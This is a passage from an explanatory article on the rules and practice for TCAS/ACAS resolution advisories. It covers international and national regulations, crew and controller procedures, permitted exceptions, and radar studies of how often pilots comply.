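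Returning promptly to the clearance limits this disruption, and telling ATC lets the controller plan around the aircraft again. The FAA adds that an immediate return should not be an aggressive one, because a steep return towards traffic that is still nearby can trigger another RA.

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

PANS-OPS uses "shall" for all these duties, but it does not have the status of ICAO's formal Standards. The foreword to the third volume describes the contents as procedures "recommended for the guidance of" flight crews and other operations staff, in areas where some international uniformity is desirable. How binding "shall" is therefore depends on what each state does with the text.

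ICAO's 2003 text also kept the sentence about captains' "best judgement and full authority" that the German investigators had criticised. Read alone, that sentence could excuse almost any response to an RA, and SERA.11014 omits it.

In European law, SERA.11014 places the eight duties directly on pilots, and a separate rule covers airlines. The airline rule, which the CAA's *CAT.OP.MPA.295 Use of airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* reproduces, is a single sentence that requires the operator to "establish operational procedures and training programmes" so that crews are competent with the equipment. It does not prescribe what the procedures contain. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011), which also made ACAS II compulsory, now has a nearly identical requirement.

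Airlines have to look to less binding documents for the contents of their procedures. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Draft Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material* (2024) states that operators' procedures "should" follow SERA.11014 and take account of ICAO's training guidelines. The CAA's *GM7 SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* also uses "should". It advises pilots to climb or descend at less than 1,500 ft per minute over the last 1,000 ft before their assigned level if they know of traffic at the next level. This avoids unnecessary RAs, and the CAA wants airlines to include it in their procedures.

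The United States has a different rule, which lets pilots deviate from a clearance to follow an RA but does not order them to follow it. The rule is in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, under *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*. This section forbids a captain to deviate from a clearance except under an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to an RA. The FAA added the RA exception in *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995), which wrote into law a policy it had applied since the first trials of TCAS. A captain who uses the exception "shall notify ATC of that deviation as soon as possible".

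The drafting is also slightly inconsistent. A separate paragraph of the section bans operating contrary to an ATC *instruction* except in an emergency, and does not mention RAs. But the reporting duty covers pilots who deviate from an "instruction" in response to an RA, which suggests that they are allowed to do so.

The direction to follow the RA is in FAA guidance. For years this was Advisory Circular 120-55, last updated in February 2011 as 120-55C. The FAA cancelled it on 20 November 2024 and replaced it with Advisory Circular 90-120. The new circular gives RAs precedence over ATC instructions, clearances and right-of-way rules, but crews "are advised to" comply. Its exception for traffic in sight is wider than ICAO's, and its opening page makes clear that it lacks the force of law.

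In the notice *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* (2008), the FAA told operators that pilots "should respond to an RA promptly" despite any contrary ATC instruction, "as required under ICAO PANS-OPS". The notice came out of a national safety programme that, according to SKYbrary's *SE165*, was meant to prevent collisions by "requiring" crews to follow RAs against ATC. But the notice is only guidance, in a series that the FAA reserves for matters of relatively low urgency or safety impact.

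The difference is smaller for airline pilots, because the advice reaches them as company procedure. The FAA must approve an airline's ACAS programme before the airline may use the equipment, and its inspectors review the manuals, operating procedures and training. A firm that flies its own small business jet generally gets the advice without that approval process.

Some states have even specified how the manual must format the rule. *Operation of Traffic/Airborne Collision Avoidance System (TCAS/ACAS) Equipment* (2005), a circular issued by the Department of Civil Aviation Malaysia under the country's Civil Aviation Act, copied ICAO's clauses and required airlines to put them in their operations manuals. Airlines had to print the procedure for a conflict between an RA and ATC in bold type and emphasise it in initial and recurrent training.

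| Text | Addressed to | Wording on RAs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANS-OPS | Pilots | "Shall" follow | International procedure, recommended as guidance |
| SERA.11014 | Pilots and controllers | "Shall" follow | Law in the EU and UK |
| CAT.OP.MPA.295 | Airlines | "Shall" have procedures and training | Law in the EU and UK |
| 14 CFR 91.123 | Pilots | May deviate from a clearance; "shall" notify ATC | US law |
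| Advisory Circular 90-120 | Pilots and operators | "Advised to" comply | US guidance |
| Malaysian circular of 2005 | Airlines and their pilots | "Shall" follow; airlines must put this in their manuals | Requirement under national law |

Malaysia's regulator copied ICAO's sentence about the captain's best judgement too. But the training guidelines attached to the same circular tell the airline to specify when a crew need not follow an RA, rather than leave this to the crew's discretion. The two passages are consistent if the airline decides the foreseeable cases in advance and the captain's judgement applies only in unforeseen ones. That seems the sensible reading, but a captain could still cite the sentence about best judgement to justify ignoring an RA.

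### The drill in the cockpit

An airline turns these duties into a standard operating procedure (SOP), a sequence that both pilots know by heart. The FAA's version runs roughly as follows, with the radio calls given here to the pilot monitoring, as is usual:

1. At "Traffic, traffic", the pilot flying keeps to the clearance and prepares for an RA. The pilot monitoring calls out where the display shows the traffic, and both look for it.
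2. At the RA, the pilot flying looks at the RA display and disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle if necessary. On aircraft whose autopilot can fly the RA, the pilots check that it is doing so and take over if it isn't.
3. If the display gives no pitch guidance, the pilot flying makes a small change of pitch, at most 5 to 7 degrees on a slow approach, then adjusts until the vertical speed needle is in the green arc.
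4. The pilot monitoring compares the vertical speed with the command, tells the pilot flying how the response is going, and keeps looking for the traffic.
5. The pilot monitoring reports "TCAS RA" as the aircraft leaves its clearance, or as soon as there is time.
6. If the command strengthens or reverses, the pilot flying responds immediately. If it weakens to "Level off", the pilot flying reduces the climb or descent accordingly.
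7. At "Clear of conflict", the pilot flying returns to the clearance and the pilot monitoring tells ATC.

If the aircraft is turning too steeply to reach the commanded climb rate, the pilot levels the wings. If the RA spoils an approach to landing, the crew goes around.

According to Tremaud, Airbus's procedures put the response to a "Climb" or "Descend" command ahead of any other action, including telling ATC. The Boeing crew at Überlingen followed that order, and their report came late and went unheard. Delaying the report can leave a controller uninformed for some seconds, but this is accepted because delaying the maneuver reduces the separation between the aircraft.

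The Malaysian circular requires pilots to show in training that their pre-flight briefing covers who will fly an RA (the pilot already flying or always the captain), what each pilot will call out, who talks to ATC, and who makes any decision not to follow the RA. If the crew hasn't agreed on who will fly, handing over the controls could easily use up the five seconds they have to respond.

SKYbrary's *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, lists the four standard radio calls:

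| Situation | What the crew says after its call sign |
|---|---|
| The aircraft starts to leave its clearance to follow an RA | "TCAS RA" |
| ATC gives an instruction that contradicts the RA | "Unable, TCAS RA" |
| The conflict is over and the aircraft is going back | "Clear of conflict, returning to", then the clearance |
| The aircraft is already back | "Clear of conflict", then the clearance and "resumed" |

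These calls date from November 2007. Before then, ICAO's procedures had crews report every RA, including the direction of any deviation. Crews now need to report only an RA that takes them off their clearance, without giving the direction. The shorter call is quicker to make and harder to garble, but it gives the controller less information.

Exact wording matters because a controller has to distinguish an RA from a traffic advisory (TA), which does not change anyone's duties. EUROCONTROL collected examples of what pilots had said, including "We had a TCAS" and "I have TCAS". The pilot of the Boeing 777 that descended against its RA had reported "We have a traffic alert". The controller did not realise there was an RA and again told the crew to descend.

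### The controller's duty

PANS-ATM, ICAO's procedures for air traffic management, bars controllers from trying to change an aircraft's path after its pilots report an RA and until they report "Clear of conflict". SERA.11014 makes this ban law. In 2003, as Tremaud quotes the rule, the ban lasted slightly longer, until the pilots reported returning to their clearance. Controllers may still tell the crew about other traffic during the ban.

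A controller stops being responsible for separation when the aircraft departs from its clearance to follow an RA or when the pilot reports the RA, whichever comes first. The ban on instructions begins only with the report. For several seconds, a controller may therefore not know that they are no longer responsible for separating two aircraft. No rule for controllers can prevent this delay, but the pilot's duty to follow the RA over a conflicting ATC instruction applies throughout it.

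Pilots must ignore instructions that contradict a resolution advisory, but forbidding controllers to give them is still useful because such instructions take up the crew's attention and add pressure to do the wrong thing. The best example is Überlingen, where the controller's second order cut short the Tupolev crew's discussion. The ban would not have applied there, however, because the controller had heard no report of an advisory. It helps only when crews report the advisory quickly.

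Responsibility for separation also returns to the controller in two steps. After "clear of conflict", the controller may give instructions again. Under SERA.11014 and PANS-ATM, the controller becomes responsible for separation later, when the crew reports that it has resumed its clearance and the controller acknowledges the report. If the crew reports that it is still returning to its clearance, the controller becomes responsible only after acknowledging the report and issuing a different clearance, which the crew must acknowledge. Both exchanges end with an acknowledgement, so pilot and controller should agree on who is responsible.

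American controllers work under a narrower ban than ICAO's. Their manual, the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, forbids only instructions "contrary to the RA procedure" that the crew has reported, so they can still order a turn. This can be useful on some closely spaced parallel approaches. If a controller breaks off one of these approaches, the FAA tells pilots to make the controller's turn but follow TCAS for their climb or descent. However, the report "TCAS RA" does not include a direction. A controller who hears only those words cannot know whether a climb or a descent would be contrary to the RA, so the safe course is to give no vertical instruction. ICAO's ban has the same effect without requiring the controller to work this out.

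The FAA revised this paragraph because participants at a 2019 FAA safety meeting concluded that controllers could misread it, according to the agency's briefing *TCAS Resolution Advisories*. Under the current text, controllers must not assume that other nearby aircraft are also responding to an RA or know what the responding aircraft will do, and must keep giving those other aircraft instructions and warnings.

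The American rules on the controller's responsibility also differ from ICAO's, relying more on the radar screen and less on an exchange of messages. Once the aircraft begins its manoeuvre, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft, terrain, obstructions or restricted airspace, but must still warn about terrain and traffic. Responsibility returns when the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude, with no radio call needed. It also returns when the controller sees that proper separation exists again, provided the crew has reported the manoeuvre complete or carried out a new clearance.

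Under PANS-ATM, as SKYbrary explains, controllers must still plan separation without relying on TCAS, and they must give aircraft the same service whether or not they have it.

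## When a pilot may disregard an advisory

Under ICAO's procedures, a pilot must follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane". This is the only general exception. ICAO does not define jeopardy, but in two notes to the clause it gives stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings precedence over TCAS and warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the RA.

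Later guidance mostly narrows the exception by naming things that do not count as jeopardy. These include a contrary instruction from air traffic control (ATC) and a crew's belief that the RA is unnecessary. The FAA calls the term "nuisance alert" a misnomer, because the system is working as designed and the crew may be unable to judge the threat in time. ICAO's technical standard does define a nuisance RA, according to the 2025 edition of EUROCONTROL's guide. Above 10,000 ft, an RA is a nuisance if the aircraft would never have been within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 ft vertically at the same moment. At lower altitudes the horizontal figure is 1.2 nautical miles, and at any altitude the test can be applied only after the encounter.

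### Warnings that outrank TCAS

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose, but a "Climb" RA usually requires raising it. Obeying the RA would make the stall worse, and the aircraft could not climb while stalled.

Windshear, a sudden change in the wind, can reduce an aircraft's airspeed and push it down when it is close to the ground. The crew needs all the available climb performance to escape, and following an RA to level off or descend would prevent them from using it.

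A ground-proximity warning means that the aircraft is likely to hit the ground unless the crew pulls up. TCAS II measures the height above the ground directly below but has no map of the terrain ahead, so it could issue an RA to descend towards a hillside. Even if the crew disregards the RA, the other aircraft may still turn away, follow its own RA or pass to one side, but the crew can avoid the hillside only by changing its own flight path.

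TCAS II applies part of this ranking automatically. When a ground-proximity or windshear warning starts, it switches to TA-only mode. Any RA in progress is replaced by a silent traffic advisory, so the pilots do not have to choose between two spoken commands. RAs remain off for ten seconds after the warning ends, which is a long time near the ground, where an RA nominally comes only 15 seconds before the closest point of approach. The crew hears no "Clear of conflict" when the RA disappears, and the other aircraft may still be a threat. EUROCONTROL therefore advises crews to keep looking for the other aircraft and to ask ATC for help.

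Published sources differ on whether a stall warning also switches off RAs. The FAA says it does, but EUROCONTROL's guide and the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* mention only ground-proximity and windshear warnings. In its 2017 study, EUROCONTROL listed a stall warning among the conditions that call for "professional judgement", along with severe weather and windshear that has not triggered an alarm. Some crews may therefore hear a stall warning and an RA together and have to apply the ranking themselves.

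### Terrain and performance limits

Terrain can also conflict with an RA before any terrain alarm sounds. The FAA's examples are a climb after take-off that has to clear obstacles and an approach towards rising ground. If "Level off" interrupts a climb out of a valley, the crew must weigh the traffic threat against hills they may know about only from a chart. The FAA doesn't rank the two threats, but it tells pilots to stay aware of the terrain and use good judgement.

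A "Climb" RA near the aircraft's maximum altitude looks like an obvious case for refusal, since the engines have little or no thrust to spare. EUROCONTROL nevertheless tells pilots not to assume that they cannot comply, because they can trade speed for height. A rough calculation shows the price. At a true airspeed of 450 knots, or about 760 ft per second, and with thrust just balancing drag, a climb of 300 ft costs about

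32 ft/s² × 300 ft ÷ 760 ft/s ≈ 13 ft/s

which is between 7 and 8 knots. A climb of 600 ft, the full vertical distance that TCAS II aims for at most cruising altitudes, costs about 15 knots. A heavy aircraft near its ceiling may not have that much margin above its stalling speed, but it may well have enough for part of the climb. After the Überlingen collision, EUROCONTROL gave pilots in this position advice that FlightGlobal quoted as "climb at least a little, but do not descend opposite to the RA".

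On some aircraft types, TCAS II does not issue climb RAs at high altitude or with the flaps set for landing. Instead, it issues an RA to descend or not to descend. On most of these aircraft, installers set the limits permanently in the hardware, so TCAS II cannot adjust them to the aircraft's current condition. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, has no such setting, and crews can receive a climb RA at the aircraft's ceiling. The FAA advises crews that receive one there to climb unless that would endanger the aircraft.

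### Switching RAs off

After an engine failure, an aircraft may be unable to climb at 1,500 ft per minute. During an emergency descent, for example after the cabin loses pressure, the crew has to get down to breathable air quickly. In such cases the crew may select TA-only mode, if the aircraft's manual allows it, instead of refusing each RA.

The FAA also suggests less drastic cases. A crew might use the mode when taking off towards traffic it can already see, such as a helicopter passing the far end of the runway. After assessing the risk, an airline might allow it at airports where it has found that unwanted RAs are likely. The crew should return to the normal mode as soon as possible.

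EUROCONTROL's *TA-only mode* (2022) explains how using this mode reduces collision protection. If the other aircraft has no TCAS II, or is also in TA-only mode, neither crew gets an RA. If the other aircraft has working RAs, its crew has to create all the vertical separation. In EUROCONTROL's example, two jets at 30,000 ft are on tracks that cross at right angles, 0.1 nautical miles apart. With both systems in normal mode, each jet moves about 430 ft vertically and they pass about 860 ft apart. With one in TA-only mode, the other has to move about 800 ft, which takes it most of the way to the next flight level and any traffic there.

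A crew can also be in TA-only mode without knowing it, because the traffic display looks normal, whereas it goes blank when TCAS is on standby. EUROCONTROL describes an investigation into two aircraft that passed 0.1 nautical miles apart horizontally. Only one crew had received an RA, and radar recordings showed that the other aircraft was in TA-only mode. The investigators could not determine whether its crew had selected the mode by mistake or the equipment had malfunctioned. Recordings of other flights suggest that many crews use the mode when there is no emergency.

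**Parallel approaches.** Airlines have the strongest routine reason to switch resolution advisories (RAs) off when two aircraft approach parallel runways side by side. At altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, aircraft within 3,341 ft of each other can trigger an RA even if they are closing slowly. At a high-altitude airport with runways 3,000 ft apart, two aircraft at similar heights can be that close while both are on their correct approach paths.

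ICAO still recommends leaving RAs on during these approaches, and EUROCONTROL and the FAA agree that the protection is worth an occasional unnecessary RA. A third aircraft may stray into the approach, and TA-only mode would also remove RAs against that aircraft. But EUROCONTROL and the FAA accept that an authority or airline may approve TA-only mode for these approaches, so practice varies.

### When the crew can see the other aircraft

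American and international guidance differ mainly on pilots who have the other aircraft in sight. The FAA, in its current circular, accepts two reasons for not following an RA. One is danger to the flight, and the other is that the crew "can ensure separation with definitive visual acquisition" of the aircraft that caused the RA.

The FAA has kept this exception through several revisions of its advice. It already had a version in 2001, and *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) described the exception as normal US practice. But in its 2008 notice to airlines, the FAA told pilots to follow an RA "despite any contradictory visual cue" and warned that even the most experienced pilots tend to believe their eyes. The notice is hard to reconcile with the circular, though the circular is newer and more detailed.

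European law does not let pilots disregard an RA because they can see the traffic. Crews could read some flight manuals as allowing this, so in *ACAS II* (2020), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA asked manufacturers to make sure that their manuals made no allowance for seeing the traffic. The bulletin is only a recommendation, but EASA points out that the law requires pilots to follow RAs in every class of airspace and in all weather.

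There are several reasons to distrust sight:

- The crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft. The traffic display is little help in telling two apart, because its bearings can be wrong by up to 30 degrees.
- It is hard to judge another aircraft's height, especially at cruising altitude or with no clear horizon. A heavy aircraft flying slowly has its nose up even in level flight, so it can look as if it is climbing.
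- The crew cannot see what the other pilot is about to do, and that pilot may be about to follow an RA.

The FAA acknowledges all three problems. It tells crews to follow the RA unless they are certain that they are watching the right aircraft and that it is not a collision hazard, and there are no other complications. Few crews could meet those conditions in the five seconds they have to respond unless they had identified the traffic well before the RA.

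The case for the American exception rests on how often RAs occur in safe traffic. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of RAs occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 ft vertically, and 12% occurred during approaches to parallel runways. They conclude that ignoring an RA does not necessarily compromise safety. That is fair, but while these figures show that many RAs were unnecessary, they don't show that pilots can tell by looking which ones are necessary.

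The exception is easiest to defend on a parallel approach, where a crew may have watched the aircraft beside it for minutes before any alert. ACAS Xo, an optional version of ACAS X, lets the crew make its visual judgement before an alert sounds. Once the crew has the other aircraft in sight within 6 nautical miles, it can designate that aircraft, and the system suppresses alerts against it while still protecting against all other aircraft. The suppression ends automatically if the designated aircraft becomes part of an encounter with several threats.

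Away from such approaches, the stricter international rule seems better. EUROCONTROL's *Bizjets are amongst us* (2017) describes a case that supports this view. A British Aerospace 125 business jet was lined up with its destination runway at 2,000 ft, outside controlled airspace, and about to descend for a visual approach. A Cessna 152, a two-seat light aircraft, was approaching the jet's path from the side at the same altitude. Neither pilot knew about the other aircraft. The Cessna then turned away from the airport, which put the two aircraft head-on.

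The jet and the Cessna began descending at almost the same moment. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory at 1,900 ft and a "Climb, climb" RA about ten seconds later, when both aircraft were passing 1,700 ft. The crew had the Cessna in sight and kept descending. After 13 seconds the RA reversed to "Descend, descend NOW", and soon afterwards the aircraft passed each other 0.2 nautical miles apart horizontally and 15 ft vertically. If the crew had followed the first RA, the vertical distance would have been more than 250 ft.

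The crew's decision was partly defensible, since it apparently saw the right aircraft and the two passed about 1,200 ft apart horizontally. But the Cessna was descending at the same time as the jet, and it is hard to see that a small aircraft is descending when viewed head-on. The crew lost nearly all the vertical separation even though it kept the Cessna in view. The reversal did not justify the decision either, because TCAS II had issued a climb advisory while there was still time to climb, and reversed it only after the jet had descended for 13 seconds.

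### Which refusals can be checked

The rules fix which warnings take priority, but the other exceptions leave the decision to the captain. This difference affects what an airline or investigator can establish later.

| Reason for not following the RA | Who or what decides | Evidence available afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity or windshear warning | Fixed ranking, which the equipment enforces | Recorded time of the warning |
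| Stall warning | Fixed ranking, which the pilot may have to apply | Recorded time of the warning, and the airspeed |
| Aircraft cannot climb as ordered | Captain | Altitude, weight, speed and thrust |
| Terrain, with no warning | Captain | Flight path and terrain; the crew's account of what it knew |
| Traffic in sight (US guidance only) | Captain | Tracks of both aircraft; the crew's account of what it saw |

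When warnings have a fixed ranking, the investigator mainly has to find out whether a higher-ranked warning was active when the crew stopped following the RA. Performance limits take more work to check, but an engineer can calculate how much climb performance the aircraft had left. A claim to have seen the traffic is much harder to test, because recorders don't store what the pilots were looking at. Radar tracks can show how far apart the aircraft passed, but a wide gap may have been luck.

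Airlines can leave pilots fewer decisions about when to disregard a resolution advisory (RA) by setting rules in advance. The FAA recommends that operations manuals state when crews must comply with an RA, how far they may manoeuvre based on what they see, and how to respond at maximum altitude. A reviewer can then compare a crew's actions with the written procedure instead of reconstructing the crew's reasoning.

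### Why a refusal must not become an opposite manoeuvre

EUROCONTROL tells pilots who cannot respond to a resolution advisory (RA) at all that they must still never manoeuvre against it. A crew told to climb may have good reason not to, but that reason does not make it safe to descend. If the other aircraft has TCAS II, its crew has probably been told to descend, and staying level at least lets that descent increase the vertical distance between the two aircraft.

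The ban also matters when the other aircraft has no TCAS II to coordinate with. After the RA, the business jet's crew only continued a descent it had already begun, but this kept the jet at the Cessna's height. A crew that is descending when it hears "Climb" and feels unable to climb should therefore at least level off if it can.

A pilot may manoeuvre opposite to an RA only when a higher-priority warning requires it. A pilot recovering from a stall may have to lower the nose during a "Climb" RA, and a pilot who hears "Pull up" must climb even if TCAS has just issued a "Descend" RA. ICAO's ban on opposite manoeuvres contains no exception, but stall and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS, so the recovery comes first. In the ground-proximity case, TCAS II has already withdrawn the RA, so the climb does not contradict an active command. After a stall, the RA may still be displayed,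 and the pilot should follow it as soon as the aircraft can safely do so.

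## How often pilots follow advisories

Most crews that receive a resolution advisory (RA) respond in the right direction, but only about half reach the required vertical speed in time. Crews respond worst to commands to climb or descend, which at most about a third fly as instructed. The best public evidence is a EUROCONTROL radar study published in 2020 and last revised in February 2022. Its results depend heavily on the definition of compliance, because a crew may respond in the right direction but too weakly or too late.

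### What the radar recorded

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS II issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder reports it to the ground radar, so the researchers could find each RA and compare the aircraft's vertical speed before and after it.

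They found 1,256 first RAs in 1,084 encounters. They excluded those shorter than eight seconds, which may not give a pilot time to respond, leaving 1,176. They could not score 144 of these, all "Monitor vertical speed" RAs, because the transponder does not report which vertical speeds the pilot has to avoid. The compliance figures are therefore based on about 1,030 RAs.

RAs are rare even in crowded airspace. In an article on the study's first edition, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) calculated one RA per 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years on average.

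Radar gives only a rough measure of how quickly pilots respond. The tracking system updates every four seconds and the RA report has no time stamp, so the point labelled "eight seconds" may be 11 seconds after the RA, which gives pilots more time to be counted as complying. Smoothing the radar track has the opposite effect, because the calculated vertical speed can lag behind the real one. Flight recorders would be more precise, but airlines seldom publish what they learn from them. Radar also can't show why a crew did not comply, so the cases counted as non-compliance include any refusals that the rules allow.

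### Two ways to score a response

Method A comes from guidance that EUROCONTROL wrote with the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment, such as eight seconds after the RA, with the speed the RA requires. A "Climb" RA requires 1,500 ft per minute and the tolerance is 300, so the aircraft must be climbing at more than 1,200 ft per minute. The method classes a slower climb as "too weak" and movement in the wrong direction as "opposite".

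Michalski and Drozdowski added Method B in 2021, after experts questioned whether a pilot could meet that standard in time. Method B accounts for what the aircraft was doing when the RA came. Like TCAS II, it assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 ft per minute every second. Eight seconds after the RA, the pilot has been accelerating for three seconds, so the vertical speed should have changed by about 1,448 ft per minute, less the tolerance of 300 ft per minute.

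Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft per minute when it gets a "Climb" RA, and eight seconds later it is climbing at 200 ft per minute. Method B sets this target:

−1,000 + (3 × 482.61) − 300 ≈ 148 ft/min

The aircraft is climbing faster than that, so under Method B the crew is following the RA. Method A requires a climb of more than 1,200 ft per minute, so under that method the response is too weak. A pilot who matched the TCAS model exactly would be climbing at only 448 ft per minute and would also fail Method A. Such a pilot will always fail Method A at eight seconds if the aircraft was descending faster than about 250 ft per minute when the climb RA began.

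By 12 seconds, the allowance has run out. The pilot has had seven seconds to accelerate, enough to change the vertical speed by almost 3,400 ft per minute, so Method B also requires the full 1,200 ft per minute. If the aircraft were still climbing at 200 ft per minute, the response would now count as weak under both methods.

The table shows the share of first RAs that crews followed under each method.

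| First RA | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Descend | 25% | 31% | 34% | 31% |
| Level off (mostly from a descent) | 42% | 68% | 69% | 68% |
| Level off (mostly from a climb) | 44% | 58% | 62% | 57% |
| All types | 37.9% | 55.1% | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The methods give very different results at eight seconds but nearly the same results at 12, so much of Method A's poor result at eight seconds is due to the early deadline. Even with the extra time, nearly half of the responses were wrong in some way.

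Under Method B at eight seconds, a further 31.4% of crews were responding weakly but in the right direction. Another 9% showed no measurable response, 4% responded too strongly and 1% went the wrong way. These overall figures cover only 894 RAs, apparently because they leave out level-off RAs that lasted less than 16 seconds. Adding up the study's more detailed tables gives 1,029 RAs and almost the same result, with 54.5% followed and 30.9% drawing a weak response.

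### Climb and descend commands

Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that compliance with climb and descend RAs never exceeded 33% by either method. Their table shows slightly more, with 41 of 122 descend RAs followed under Method B, so the maximum was about a third. Compliance did not improve when the deadline was extended to 16 seconds. Under Method A, pilots then followed 14% of climb RAs and 23% of descend RAs, although only 81 of these RAs lasted that long.

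Crews that responded weakly to a climb RA seldom reached the target within the next four seconds. At eight seconds, Method B classed 61 responses to climb RAs as weak, and 37 of those RAs were still active four seconds later. By then, three of the 37 crews had reached the target and 33 were still responding weakly. Another 22 crews had not responded at eight seconds and still had an active RA four seconds later, when 20 of them still showed no response. By contrast, more than half of the crews that were slow to stop a descent after a level-off RA had met the standard four seconds later.

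A weak climb greatly reduces the separation gained. In the earlier example of two jets at 8,000 ft, a crew that climbed at 1,500 ft per minute would gain about 460 ft, which exceeds the 350 ft target. At 750 ft per minute, it would gain only about 240 ft.

Compliance was lowest among aircraft in level flight. Under Method B, only two of 38 followed a climb or descend RA, and 24 showed no measurable response. Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that crews comply better when the RA agrees with the direction they are already moving. This was true of climb RAs, which 40% of climbing crews and 25% of descending crews followed. But climbing crews were also slightly more likely to follow descend RAs, at 43% against 37% of descending crews. The groups are too small to support a general rule.

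In Michalski and Drozdowski's data, crews seldom responded correctly to RAs at any altitude, but they moved against them more often at low altitude. Under Method A, 24 of 107 aircraft below about 10,000 ft were moving against a climb or descend RA after eight seconds, compared with nine of 163 above that height. Many people in aviation believe that crews disregard RAs mainly at low altitude, where they can more easily see the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski say their data contradict this, because crews also flew RAs badly at high altitude, but the belief may be partly right about the most dangerous errors.

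Under Method B, airline crews followed 59% of RAs, compared with 51% for cargo operators, 41% for military and other flights, and 40% for business aircraft. The airline and business figures are based on 763 and 185 RAs, but the cargo and military groups had fewer than 50 each. Crews of aircraft registered in the European system followed RAs about as often as other crews, and there was no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

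The researchers also scored 169 second RAs, but only by Method A. More than 80% were weakened commands to level off. In nearly half of those cases the crew was still climbing or descending too fast eight seconds later.

Crews mishandled more than half of the RAs that strengthened or reversed an earlier one, which Michalski and Drozdowski call particularly concerning. Most RAs in this category were ordinary climb or descend commands that followed a milder first RA. Only five were reversals, and one was an "Increase climb". Crews flew three of those six correctly and responded too strongly to another, so the study provides almost no evidence on how pilots handle a reversal.

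### Did a third of crews fly the wrong way?

The study's most repeated finding is that about a third of crews did the opposite of what their TCAS advisory required. IFATCA and IFALPA, the international federations of air traffic controllers' and pilots' associations, warned in a joint notice, *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, that 34% "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction". FlightGlobal reported 33%. Both figures were based on the study's first edition, which used only Method A.

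Method A tests which way the aircraft is moving, not which way the pilot manoeuvred. If the aircraft in the worked case had still been descending at 400 ft per minute after eight seconds, the response would count as opposite under Method A, even though the pilot had cut the descent rate by more than half. It would count as weak under Method B.

This mattered most for level-off RAs, which made up 315 of the 348 "opposite" responses under Method A. In their 2020 article, Drozdowski and Michalski wrote that crews increased the vertical speed instead of reducing it in about 40% of level-off RAs. The results from Method B do not support that explanation. Under that method, the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction by more than 300 ft per minute in only one of 759 level-off RAs.

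Most of the others were slowing their climb or descent too late. The researchers found that aircraft in this group had typically been climbing or descending at more than 2,100 ft per minute when the RA came. From that rate, a pilot who followed the TCAS model exactly would still be climbing or descending at about 650 ft per minute after eight seconds. For commands to stop a climb, the "opposite" share fell from 42% at eight seconds to 22% at 12 seconds and 14% at 16 seconds. In one case the crew took more than 20 seconds to comply, and the aircraft still passed 952 ft apart vertically.

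Method B's figure of about 1% counts only crews that made matters worse, so a crew that ignores a "Climb" RA and keeps descending at the same speed is recorded as "no response". The business jet that nearly hit a Cessna did roughly this. In the study's breakdown by vertical speed, ten crews changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction, and another 40 kept moving in the wrong direction with no measurable change. Together they make up about 5% of the 1,029 RAs.

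Michalski and Drozdowski accept that Method A may count too many opposite responses, but they want data from the aircraft themselves before choosing between the methods. Such data would help settle how many crews comply fully. The claim that a third of crews manoeuvred against their RAs already does not hold up, because the same recordings show that nearly all of those aircraft were correcting late or not responding.

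### American measurements

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes an older American study that found even lower compliance, using radar monitoring around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006. For climb RAs, only 13% of pilots responded within five seconds and reached 1,500 ft per minute. Another 63% manoeuvred in the right direction but more slowly or more gently, and 24% manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

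Later authors have sometimes changed these numbers. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) gives them as 13%, 64% and 23% and applies them to RAs in general. The original figures cover only climb RAs, which crews in the European data followed much less often than level-off commands.

Conditions around Boston were also unusual. The radar recorded one RA per 116 flight hours, more than 50 times the European rate. American controllers often let pilots keep themselves apart by sight in good weather, including on approaches to Boston's parallel runways, and TCAS II cannot take this into account. Kuchar and Drumm believed that some of the pilots who maneuvered opposite to their RAs had the traffic in sight. They still considered this dangerous because both aircraft could end up climbing or descending together, as happened before the Überlingen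 collision. The radar also updated only about every five seconds, so it was poorly suited to judging whether pilots reacted within five seconds.

Londner and Moss had far more data, 80,955 encounters recorded by a network of American radars between 2008 and 2016. They used a much looser test, counting a crew as complying if the aircraft reached 400 ft per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds of a climb or descend RA. They found that 56% complied, or 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways. Compliance was only 29% when the RA required the aircraft to change from a climb to a descent or the reverse. In such cases on parallel approaches, it was 7%, and nearly all of those RAs were commands to climb, which meant abandoning the landing.

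Their 56% and EUROCONTROL's 55% measure different things. An aircraft climbing at 500 ft per minute 12 seconds after a "Climb" RA would pass the American test but fail both European ones. The European figure also includes level-off RAs, which crews follow more often. Earlier radar studies cited by Londner and Moss found compliance of 41% for climbs and 59% for descents in the United States, and 59% for the two combined in Europe.

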